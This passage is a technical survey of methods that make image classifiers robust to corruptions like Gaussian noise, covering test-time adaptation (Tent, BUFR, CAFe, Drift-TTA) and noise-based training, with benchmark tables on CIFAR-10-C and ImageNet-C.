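The two-class example suggests how both results can be true. If half the images are clean and the rest are shifted by 0.8, the batch mean is 0.4. Subtracting it removes half the shift, and the error on corrupted images falls from 17% to 5.9%. If instead half the images are shifted by +0.8 and half by −0.8, the batch mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the error stays at 17%.

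One remedy is to normalize each image by its own statistics, as group normalization does for groups of channels. A ResNet-50 trained with group normalization had an error of 57.3% on the shuffled images, but this approach requires training a new network.

*FFT-based Selection and Optimization of Statistics for Robust Recognition* (Camuffo, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) introduces FROST, a method that chooses normalisation settings for each image separately. FROST measures the strength of the highest spatial frequencies in the image and compares the result with stored averages for five groups: noise, defocus blur, other blurs, contrast and brightness. It then loads the settings for the closest group, or general settings if two groups match almost equally well. It needs no test batch, and the stored averages and settings add 0.7% to the size of the model.

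FROST's settings come from training the normalisation layers on labelled images with the benchmark's own corruptions, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage. FROST therefore avoids gradient steps only during testing. The table shows its results on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 already trained with strong augmentation. Corruption errors are relative to AlexNet's.

| Method | Gaussian noise, all levels | Gaussian noise, levels 4–5 | Clean error |
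|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented network | 46% | 58% | 24.9% |
| FROST, cautious | 46% | 58% | 26.1% |
| FROST, less cautious | 60% | 45% | 28.0% |

The cautious version uses the general settings more often and does not improve results on Gaussian noise. The less cautious version improves results on strong noise but does worse over all levels taken together. FROST identified the right group for 79% of the images with strong Gaussian noise, but only 44% across all levels. The specialised settings were also trained on strong corruption.

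Training the normalisation layers seems to matter more than choosing between settings. On Tiny-ImageNet with Gaussian noise at level 5, an 18-layer network reached 1.6% accuracy without repair, 57.9% with general settings and 62.0% with FROST. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose only from 53.5% with general settings to 54.2% with FROST.

### Unbalanced classes

The mean of a batch depends on what the images show as well as on the corruption. In the two-class example, a batch with too many images of class +1 has a higher mean even without a shift. Subtracting the whole mean then pushes that class toward the threshold. The table keeps the true shift at 0.8 and varies the share of class +1 in a large batch.

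| Share of class +1 | Error without correction | Error after subtracting the batch mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| 75% | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 3.5% | 31.0% |

Removing only the true shift would give an error of 2.3% in every row. The correction still helps when the imbalance is mild, but at 90% it makes the error nine times as large. If class −1 makes up 90% of the batch instead, the imbalance cancels the shift and the batch mean is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the error stays at 31%.

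Mixing in the stored mean limits the harm but raises the error in balanced batches. Giving it half the weight happens to remove exactly the right amount when 90% of the images belong to class +1. In a balanced batch, it leaves half the shift in place, and the error is 5.9% instead of 2.3%. Without labels, the batch mean alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. FROST avoids this problem because its settings don't depend on the other images in the batch.

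Yang, Chen and Huang tested TALOR on uncorrupted ImageNet images with unequal class frequencies. Accuracy fell by only 0.46 points even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. This test is milder than a similar one on CIFAR-10 would be, because the most common of 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.5% of the images, while the same pattern over ten classes would give it 40%. Because the images were uncorrupted, the test also does not show whether TALOR can separate a shift caused by noise from one caused by class frequencies.

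CIFAR-10-C avoids most of these difficulties because each corruption and severity level has its own set of images, with all classes equally common. A method that calculates its statistics from a whole set therefore has nearly ideal conditions, and its score is little evidence of how well it would work with uneven classes, such as images from a camera that records mostly trucks.

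## Updating the network at test time until its features look clean

Unlike the closed-form maps in the previous section, test-time adaptation by gradient descent changes the network's trained weights, using only unlabelled corrupted images. At each step, the method computes a loss on a batch of these images and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to reduce it. The loss can reward confident predictions or measure how far the features are from a stored description of clean ones.

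### Tent, the baseline without a clean target

Tent, a method from 2020, rewards confidence. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, Tent lowers the entropy

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tent normalises each batch with its own BN statistics and updates only the scale γ and offset β of the BN layers, about 0.1% of the weights in an 18-layer residual network.

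Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. But lowering the entropy raises the probability of whichever class is already most likely. With two classes, going from 70% and 30% to 99% and 1% lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.06, even if the leading class is wrong. Tent has no record of clean features, so its loss cannot pull the features back toward them.

### What Bottom-Up Feature Restoration stores

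*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) addresses measurement shifts, which are changes in how a picture is recorded, such as a different scanner or a noisier camera. The old features would still separate the classes if the network could compute them from the new pictures. The paper's method, BUFR, therefore freezes the final linear layer and adapts the layers before it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often keeps the early layers and retrains the last.

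Before deployment, BUFR passes the clean training images through the network and stores an eight-bin histogram for each final feature and class score. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten scores, so BUFR stores the share of images in each of 4,176 bins, plus the minimum and maximum of each feature and score. The same statistics for CIFAR-100 take up 0.02 megabytes, compared with 49 for the network and 150 for the training images.

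A histogram records the shape of a distribution, not just its mean and variance. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the distributions of many features have two peaks, which Eastwood and colleagues interpret as the feature being "detected" or "not detected". Impulse noise merges the two peaks into one and leaves the mean almost unchanged. Shifting and rescaling such a feature cannot separate the peaks again, but changing the weights in earlier layers might.

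BUFR uses soft bin counts, in which each value contributes mostly to its own bin and slightly to its neighbours, so the counts change smoothly as the value moves. Ordinary bin counts don't work for gradient descent because a small change in a feature usually leaves it in the same bin.

For each feature and score, the mismatch between the clean bin shares π and the test shares π′ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence,

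D = ½ Σ_b π_b log(π_b/π′_b) + ½ Σ_b π′_b log(π′_b/π_b)

and the loss adds up D over all features and scores. Suppose a feature is "on" for 20% of clean images but for 50% of noisy ones. With two bins, D is 0.21. It falls to zero when the adapted network switches the feature on for 20% of the noisy images, whichever images those are.

### Why it starts near the input

FR, the simpler version of the method, updates all layers before the final one together. BUFR first trains only the block of layers nearest the input, for 30 passes through the test images, then unfreezes the next block and continues upward. It also lowers the learning rate as it unfreezes more blocks.

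The reasoning is that a change in brightness or sharpness should require new edge detectors but not new features for recognizing a frog. If the first layers can produce their usual output again, the later ones can stay as they are. An experiment on handwritten characters with altered backgrounds supports this. The corruption shifted the feature distributions in every layer, but retraining only the first layer brought the distributions in all later layers close to normal. FR changed the weights of all layers by similar amounts, while BUFR changed mainly the early ones.

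Bottom-up training fails when early layers cannot undo the change. On digits shifted sideways, BUFR averaged 64.5% accuracy, no better than the unadapted network, while FR reached 76.7%.

### Accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C

Eastwood and colleagues compared the methods using ResNet-18, which scores 95.3% on clean images. Their tables don't list a severity level, but the 27.7% accuracy under Gaussian noise without adaptation suggests level 5. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so a network that is 90% sure but right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 points.

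| Method | 19 corruptions: accuracy | 19 corruptions: calibration error | Gaussian noise: accuracy | Gaussian noise: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.8% | 28.2 | 27.7% | 57.6 |
| Fresh BN statistics | 80.4% | 11.2 | 69.2% | 18.5 |
| Tent | 86.6% | 12.8 | 81.3% | 18.0 |
| FR (all layers at once) | 87.2% | 11.3 | 81.9% | 15.9 |
| BUFR (bottom-up) | 89.4% | 10.0 | 85.9% | 13.3 |

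Under Gaussian noise, fresh BN statistics recover 61% of the lost accuracy, Tent 79%, FR 80% and BUFR 86%. FR, which trains all layers at once to restore clean features, is barely better than Tent here, and most of BUFR's lead comes from the order in which it trains the layers. The lead is largest under impulse noise, where BUFR reaches 89.3% and FR 76.6%. Impulse noise leaves most pixel values unchanged, so retrained early layers have more of the original information to use.

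Under Gaussian noise, BUFR is better calibrated than Tent mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. Eastwood and colleagues instead attribute its better calibration to its not pushing for confident predictions, but BUFR is still nearly as overconfident as its error rate allows. A network that always predicts with complete confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate. BUFR's error rate is 14.1% and its calibration error is 13.3 points, while Tent's are 18.7% and 18.0 points. BUFR's target may explain its overconfidence, since the stored histograms come from training images, on which networks usually make very confident predictions.

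These accuracies are also somewhat inflated for every adapted network, because the researchers chose learning rates using labelled images from the corrupted test domain. They acknowledge that a real user would rarely have such images.

### How many images it needs, and whether the features return

The data-efficiency tests used other data sets, including EMNIST-DA, which contains handwritten characters from 47 classes under 13 kinds of change. SHOT-IM, the comparison method, lowers the entropy of each prediction while keeping the predicted classes varied.

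| Method | 5 images per class | 50 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT-IM | 48.3% | 54.7% | 73.4% |
| FR | 50.8% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| BUFR | 78.0% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

With five unlabelled images per class, BUFR did better than the other two methods did with 400. The advantage was much smaller on tissue slides from different hospitals. With five images per class, FR scored 84.6% and BUFR 84.5%, compared with 82.6% for fresh BN statistics. With more than 15,000 per class, FR and BUFR both scored slightly below SHOT-IM. Bottom-up training therefore needs less data on some shifts, but no one has tested whether this holds under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C.

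EMNIST-DA also pairs its altered characters with clean versions, so Eastwood and colleagues could measure how closely each feature returned to its clean value. The average distance was 3.2 without adaptation, 1.8 with FR and 1.2 with BUFR. SHOT-IM raised accuracy from 29.5% to 70.3% but only reduced the distance to 2.9. Accuracy after adaptation is therefore weak evidence of restoration, since a network can evidently learn to classify corrupted pictures well without restoring its old features.

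### Matching covariances in small groups

BUFR treats each feature separately, so its loss does not directly measure whether features vary together as they should. CAFe, from Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai (2022), in *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation*, stores the mean μs and covariance Σs of the clean features instead. For a test batch with mean μt and covariance Σt, it treats both sets of features as normally distributed and computes

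½ [ log(det Σs / det Σt) − d + tr(Σs⁻¹Σt) + (μt − μs)ᵀ Σs⁻¹ (μt − μs) ]

where d is the number of features. The loss averages this with the same expression in the other direction.

With a batch of 256 images and 2,048 features, the determinant of Σt is zero and the loss becomes infinite. CAFe avoids this by dividing the features into 128 groups, keeping strongly correlated ones together, and comparing covariances only within each group. If the groups were equal in size, each would have 16 features, and the number of stored covariances would fall from about 2.1 million to 17,408.

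CAFe also uses SHOT-IM's two-part loss, because a single normal distribution has no separate clusters for classes such as cats and frogs. On CIFAR-10-C at severity level 5, the full method did better than Tent and FR, and its lead was larger when one test set mixed all 15 corruptions. Removing the SHOT-IM loss lowered accuracy noticeably, but a version that ignored correlations between features remained competitive. The covariances that give the method its name therefore seem to matter less than keeping the classes apart.

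### Learning to clean the picture by comparing features

In *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026) freeze the classifier and train a de-corruption network in front of it. The network has 6.2 million weights and turns each test picture into a new one. Its loss compares features inside the classifier, so training needs no clean version of the test picture.

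The comparison uses geometric quantiles, an extension of ordinary quantiles to many dimensions. For a point z and a set of features X, the quantile index is

U(z) = average of (z − X) / ‖z − X‖

Each term is an arrow of length 1 pointing from a feature toward z. In one dimension, the arrows are +1 or −1, so U is the share of values below z minus the share above. It is 0 at the median and 0.5 where three quarters of the values are below z. In many dimensions, U also has a direction. The loss is the average squared difference between the test index and the clean index, measured at selected clean features. Two distributions with the same index everywhere are identical, so the method can in principle detect differences that histograms of single features miss. But it has to store individual clean features, 10,000 in one typical setup.

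The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity level 5, averaged over 15 corruptions.

| Classifier | No adaptation | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.4% | 79.4% |
| Compact convolutional transformer | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| Compact vision transformer | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| ViT-Lite, a small vision transformer | 53.2% | 69.0% |

Danda and colleagues cite 82.2% for SoTTA, which adapts a ResNet-18 through its BN layers. Quantile matching is therefore somewhat weaker on that type of network, and its main advantage is that it also works on transformers without BN. The best result in the table reflects the classifier as much as the method, because the convolutional transformer already scored 80.3% before adaptation.

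### Correcting drift in every layer

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) describes Drift-TTA, a method that does most of its learning before the test. It follows an image's features through all the blocks of a transformer and adds small correction modules, called adapters, to a frozen network. An adapter adds αABx to the output of a linear layer with input x, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has rank at most 4. A starts at zero, so the adapters initially change nothing.

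Training minimizes the squared distance, summed over blocks, between the corrected features of a corrupted image and the original network's features for the clean version. Another term does the same for the class scores. A version that needs no clean images corrupts an already corrupted image further and trains the adapters to undo the added corruption. At test time, the weights stay fixed, and the online version adjusts only the strengths α (36 numbers in these transformers) by minimizing entropy, as Tent does.

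Updating a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) at test time raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise from 43.8% to 83.8% with clean training images and to 82.0% without them. Tent left accuracy at 43.8%. The 83.8% result comes from 2,000 test images and the 82.0% result from 10,000, so the small difference between them is uncertain.

Sabour and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters for each test corruption on the other 14 corruptions. For the Gaussian noise test, training therefore included shot noise and impulse noise, and Ford and colleagues showed how much training on one kind of noise helps with another. Drift-TTA's large gain is thus best compared with those of the trained restorers described earlier rather than with Tent's, because Tent receives no corrupted images before the test.

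The version without clean images can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, with a larger transformer, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 42.0% to 73.6% but lowered it under impulse noise from 54.1% to 45.3%.

### Copying features to a second network

*Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (Karatsiolis and Kamilaris, 2025) presents DAFR², which uses corrupted images during the original training. A first network learns to classify labelled clean images, while unlabelled corrupted images also update its batch normalization statistics. A second network learns to reproduce the first network's features on both kinds of image. The final classifier combines the second network's features with the first network's last layer.

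DAFR² had an average error of 10.83% on CIFAR-10-C with ResNet-18, over 19 corruptions and all five severity levels. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris list an error of 14% for Tent. This difference doesn't show which loss is better, because many of the results in their comparison come from larger networks and different procedures, and DAFR² also has labelled clean data throughout.

The theoretical explanation concludes that batch normalization (BN) removes all correlation between features, but rescaling each channel separately leaves correlations unchanged. Also, the second network's target for a noisy frog image is the first network's feature for that same noisy image, not for the clean one. The gain plausibly comes from the second network learning to reproduce the benefit of fresh BN statistics without needing a new batch each time.

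### Training with noise on the features

Osowiechi, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, in *NC-TTT*, add a second task to the original training. The method adds Gaussian noise ε to a clean feature with D dimensions, sometimes with a small standard deviation σ_s and sometimes with a larger one, σ_o. A small classifier learns to tell the two cases apart. If both are equally common, the probability that the noise was the small kind is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with

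u = D log(σ_o/σ_s) − ½ (1/σ_s² − 1/σ_o²) ‖ε‖²

When σ_o is twice σ_s, the small classifier's answer changes at a typical deviation of 1.36σ_s per dimension, so it learns roughly where clean features end. At test time, adaptation updates the main network until the features of corrupted images fall on the clean side of that boundary.

At severity level 1 of CIFAR-10-C, NC-TTT had the best accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise result is surprising because NC-TTT trains with Gaussian noise. ClusT3, an earlier method from the same group, did better on both corruptions. Like NC-TTT, it adds a training task, in which the network learns to sort features into clusters. All the results below are for Gaussian noise and a 50-layer residual network.

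| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.38% | 50.53% | 33.99% | 28.02% |
| Fresh BN statistics | 79.22% | 71.31% | 64.55% | 61.39% |
| Tent | 79.52% | 71.43% | 64.67% | 61.19% |
| ClusT3 | 90.35% | 86.07% | 81.55% | 79.14% |
| NC-TTT | 90.29% | 85.37% | 81.09% | 78.09% |

At level 1, the difference from ClusT3 is six images in 10,000, effectively a tie. It grows to about one percentage point at level 4, which is a small but real weakness.

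The surprise also comes from wrongly equating noise in features with noise in pixels. The noise that NC-TTT adds to features is independent between positions and has zero mean, but pixel noise has neither property after it passes through convolution and ReLU. The added noise marks the edge of the clean region and does not train the network to recognise noisy images.

Tent's results show why numbers from different papers should not be put in one table. Tent gained almost nothing over fresh BN statistics here, but it gained 12 points in the comparison by Eastwood and colleagues, where it could pass through the test images many times.

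### How a perfect match can give the wrong class

Most of these losses compare the distribution of features across many images, so they can be low even when individual images have the wrong features. Suppose a clean test set has 50 cats on one side of the decision boundary and 50 dogs on the other. After adaptation to noise, the first side has 40 cats and 10 dogs, and the second has 10 cats and 40 dogs. If each group of 50 has the same distribution of features as before, every histogram, covariance and quantile matches, and the loss is zero even though the network misclassifies 20% of the images.

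Danda and colleagues give a more extreme example with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Rotating the figure by 180° swaps the crescents exactly. An adaptation method that can only rotate the data therefore has two perfect solutions, one with every label right and one with every label wrong.

They prove that matching quantiles also minimizes the error between paired images if training starts close enough to the right solution that no wrong match is nearby. They therefore initialize their de-corruption network to leave images unchanged. They argue that this is close enough because the classifier still gets many corrupted images right. The argument is weaker under strong noise, when an unadapted network may misclassify most images. In one test with Gaussian noise at level 5, the quantile loss and the error between paired features both fell during training.

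Features can also be matched one class at a time. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2022) introduces CFA, which stores an average clean feature for every class. CFA pulls the average feature of the test images predicted to be frogs toward the clean frog average, while also matching the overall distribution. With a large vision transformer (ViT-B16) on CIFAR-10-C at level 5, matching only the overall distribution gave an error of 8.7%, and adding the class averages lowered it to 8.4%. On ImageNet-C, the improvement was larger, from 46.7% to 43.9%. But the predicted classes come from the network being updated, so a cat mistaken for a frog pushes the update in the wrong direction.

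Wrong matches are unavoidable when class frequencies differ between the test set and the clean record. If the test set has 70 cats and 30 dogs but the clean record has equal numbers, a perfect match has to match at least 20 cats to dogs. Eastwood and colleagues saw this effect on a set of object pictures with shifted class frequencies. Equalising the classes raised BUFR's accuracy from 72.9% to 83.1%, although the unadapted network did slightly worse on the balanced set.

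### Collapse

A network can minimize the entropy of its predictions without classifying images correctly. For example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image as a frog with complete confidence has zero entropy and 10% accuracy. Gradient descent can move toward such a solution, especially when it can update many weights.

SHOT-IM prevents this by subtracting the entropy of the average prediction from the average entropy of individual predictions. The network that always answers "frog" has a loss of 0. An equally confident network that spreads its answers evenly over ten classes has a loss of −log 10, or −2.3, so minimising the loss favours varied answers. A stored record of clean features has a similar effect, since features that all look like frogs would not match it.

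Kojima and colleagues tested these safeguards with ViT-B16 on ImageNet-C at level 5, where the unadapted network had an error of 61.9%. The table compares updating only the normalisation layers' scales and offsets with updating every weight.

| Loss | Error, normalisation layers only | Error, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tent's entropy loss | 50.6% | 59.1% |
| SHOT-IM | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| CFA | 43.9% | 41.8% |

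With Tent's entropy loss, allowing every weight to change almost cancels the benefit of adaptation, while the other two losses work well in this setting. All these runs used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient step. In a separate test on the normalisation layers, Tent failed badly without clipping or with a large learning rate, while CFA did well in both cases. Limiting which weights can change is therefore mainly a precaution for the entropy loss, and a better loss can make it unnecessary.

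### Forgetting clean images

A network adapted to noise may do worse when the noise goes away, as You and colleagues found with BN statistics. Changing the weights adds to the risk, because restoring the old statistics no longer restores the old network. BUFR computes its test-time loss only on corrupted images, with no term to protect performance on clean ones. A user can keep a copy of the original weights but must know when to switch back.

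DAFR² avoids the problem by training on both kinds of image, and its clean accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary network. Quantile matching never changes the classifier, so removing the de-corruption network leaves exactly the original classifier.

Drift-TTA includes what Sabour and colleagues call a quietness loss, which penalises the adapters for changing the features of clean images. When training has no clean images, the loss uses moderately corrupted ones instead, so this protection is lost. The online version also resets its 36 strengths after every batch, which stops errors from building up across batches but also prevents it from accumulating knowledge about a lasting corruption.

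### Running cost

In the main comparison, FR made 150 passes through the test images. With 10,000 images in batches of 256, this took about 6,000 gradient steps per corruption. Eastwood and colleagues also tested a single pass of about 40 steps, averaging the accuracy over the batches as they arrived. The table shows accuracy under Gaussian noise with the same ResNet-18.

| Method | Single pass | Many passes |
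|---|---|---|
| Fresh BN statistics | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Tent | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| FR | 80.6% | 81.9% |

With many passes, FR is only 0.6 points ahead of Tent, but with one pass it is 8.3 points ahead. The main practical benefit of a clean-feature target is therefore faster adaptation, at least when all layers train together. BUFR is hard to use in a single pass because the user has to choose how many steps each block gets without knowing how many images will arrive.

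Quantile matching avoids updating the classifier but requires training a second, de-corruption network. In a typical setup on CIFAR-100-C, this network increased the time per pass from 1.44 to 2.03 seconds and peak memory from 765 to 1,429 megabytes. Drift-TTA's adapters need up to 4,000 training steps beforehand and can then run without gradient steps. Its online version adjusts few parameters, but they are spread throughout the network, so each adjustment still requires a backward pass through most of the layers.

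## Training the network so that noise changes its features less

Test-time adaptation changes a network after it receives noisy images. Anyone who controls the original training can prepare the network beforehand, either by training it on noisy images or by penalizing changes in its output caused by noise. The network then needs no inserted module or batch of test images, but this training also changes its clean features.

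### Gaussian augmentation

Gaussian augmentation adds noise to the training pictures and keeps their labels. Ford and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 this way, repeating four steps for every batch of 128 pictures:

1. Flip, shift and crop each picture at random, as in ordinary training.
2. Draw a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and an upper limit.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise of that strength to every colour value.
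4. Update all the weights to make the correct label more probable for the noisy picture.

The main choice is the upper limit on the training noise. Ford and colleagues tried 0.1, which matches the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, and 0.4. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels. Its last column is for adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to increase the network's error as much as possible.

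| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
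| Snow | 83.3% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| Elastic transform | 84.8% | 82.2% | 81.8% |
| Pixelate | 74.0% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Average | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

The overall gain of about five points comes entirely from the three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, average accuracy falls from 80.7% to 79.4%, because losses on fog, contrast and motion blur slightly outweigh large gains on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. With noise up to σ = 0.4, the overall average is 74.7%, lower than with ordinary training.

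The losses on fog and contrast grow with severity. At the mildest contrast reduction, the noise-trained network scores 90.5% and the ordinary one 94.7%. At level 3 the scores are 63.7% and 93.7%, and at level 5 they are 19.4% and 85.7%. Under the heaviest fog, the scores are 38.0% and 76.6%. A plausible reason is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore small differences between pixels. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the strongest contrast reduction lowers that deviation to about 0.04, well below that of the strongest training noise.

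Noise training lowers accuracy much less on clean pictures. Under the lightest fog, which barely changes a picture, the noise-trained network scores 91.5% and the ordinary one 94.9%.

### Memorizing noisy pictures

A network trained on noisy pictures still makes errors on test pictures with the same noise. When Ford and colleagues trained a network at σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. Test accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25, where training accuracy was still 99.4%.

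The noise removes too little information to explain most of this gap. FlowPure, the denoising method described earlier, averaged 91.6% accuracy at σ = 0.15 with a frozen network of similar design. If both groups measured σ on the same pixel scale, accuracy above 90% is therefore possible at this noise level, but Ford and colleagues' training did not reach it. Their network had enough capacity to memorize the 50,000 training pictures despite the noise, and what it memorized did not help it classify new ones.

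### Tuning the noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) gained more robustness from the same idea on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of one fixed σ and left half of each batch clean. The best σ was about 0.5, larger than the σ of any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
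|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise at the benchmark's five σ values | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, independent between pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, correlated between neighbours | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Training at the benchmark's own noise levels gave 67% accuracy on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for training at σ = 0.5, but the stronger fixed noise helped more with other corruptions. Training at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on glass blur from 27% to 38%, on pixelation from 45% to 55% and on JPEG compression from 53% to 62%. Laugros and colleagues had found that these corruptions overlap with noise because they also damage fine texture. Accuracy under contrast reduction stayed at 39%, and under fog it fell from 46% to 44%.

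Rusak and colleagues also repeated their training on Inception v3, the network that Ford and colleagues had used for ImageNet. On the released JPEG files, Rusak and colleagues' training with σ = 0.4 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 42.0% to 60.8%, whereas Ford and colleagues' training had gained less than four points. Training on noise therefore does not have to produce a network that fails when compression slightly alters the noise. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 78.1%, whereas it had fallen from 75.9% to 74.2% in the earlier work. The two recipes differ in the starting weights, the choice of σ and the share of clean pictures, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

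Adding noise to only 10% of the training pictures can substantially cut a network's loss on a fully noisy test set, with little harm to its performance on clean pictures. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with nine different shares of noisy pictures, from none to all, and repeated each setting ten times. When the noise was strong (σ = 0.5), the harm to clean performance grew with the share of noisy pictures.

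The best strength clearly depends on picture size. An upper limit of 0.4 was too much for CIFAR-10, while 0.5 suited ImageNet's larger pictures.

### Noise that a second network designs

Gaussian noise may not be the most useful noise to train on. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a small generator to turn random numbers into noise that raises the classifier's error as much as possible. In the basic version, the generator handles each pixel separately, so it controls the distribution of the noise values but cannot create patterns across the image. The method rescales every noise sample to the same total size, about that of clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

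Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier generators, which keeps the classifier from forgetting how to handle that earlier noise. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below the accuracy from training with plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

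Training with learned noise scores 1.7 points higher than training with plain Gaussian noise on the whole benchmark, and 0.6 points higher outside the noise group. It has a larger effect on how much noise it takes to cause an error. The median size of Gaussian noise needed was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after Gaussian training and 137 after training with learned noise. A version whose noise could be correlated across 3×3 pixels did better on snow, which also forms small clumps.

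### Tying clean and noisy predictions together

Augmentation treats a noisy picture as one more labelled example. A consistency loss also uses the fact that the noisy picture has a clean original:

L = CE(p(x), y) + λ D(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)), with D(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Here p(x) and p(x̃) are the network's class probabilities for the clean picture and its noisy copy. The cross-entropy CE is lower when the network gives the correct label y a higher probability on the clean picture, and λ sets the weight of D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network gives "frog" 90% and "cat" 10% on the clean picture but 60% and 40% on the noisy one, D is 0.23.

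A feature restorer is trained to match a fixed target, the clean feature of a frozen network. In this loss, the same trainable weights produce both predictions, so training can change both. It can make the noisy picture's features more like those of the clean one, or it can stop the network from relying on details that noise would destroy, which a restorer cannot do. Ignoring those details can lower clean accuracy, and the cross-entropy term limits the drop. Without that term, a network that gave every picture the same probabilities would reach the lowest possible loss.

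Stability training, an early method of this kind, adds slight noise and penalizes any resulting change in the prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 this way, and it did worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary network at every setting they tried. Weak noise may have been part of the problem, since strong noise worked best in Rusak and colleagues' experiments.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, use the loss above with noise of many strengths. Their method, DiGN, draws σ uniformly between 0 and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. When the noise is weak, the average of D is approximately

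(σ_max² / 6) Σ_k p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖²

where the gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of class k changes with the pixels. The loss therefore directly penalizes a network whose predictions are sensitive to small pixel changes. In this approximation, varying σ up to 0.2 has the same effect as a fixed σ of 0.115, slightly above the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C.

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18. "Other noise" is the average over shot, impulse and speckle noise.

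| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Other noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 48.1% | 60.3% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian augmentation, σ up to 0.2 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| DiGN | 93.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |

With DiGN, Gaussian noise lowers the network's accuracy by only 2.5 points from its clean accuracy. DiGN is one point more accurate than plain augmentation on noise and two points more accurate on clean pictures. The gain on clean pictures may have little to do with consistency, because the plain version computed its classification loss only on noisy pictures. A fairer comparison would have left half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues did. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also chose their settings for high accuracy on the noise corruptions, which probably makes DiGN look slightly better than it is.

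### AugMix and broad augmentation

AugMix, from Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), is the usual baseline for training that does not target noise. It builds several chains of random operations, applies each chain to the picture and blends the results. The operations include rotating, shearing and shifting the picture, reducing the number of colour shades, and inverting bright pixels. AugMix makes two such blends and penalizes disagreement among the predictions for the original and the two blends:

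⅓ [ D(p₁ ‖ p̄) + D(p₂ ‖ p̄) + D(p₃ ‖ p̄) ]

where p̄ is the average of the three predictions.

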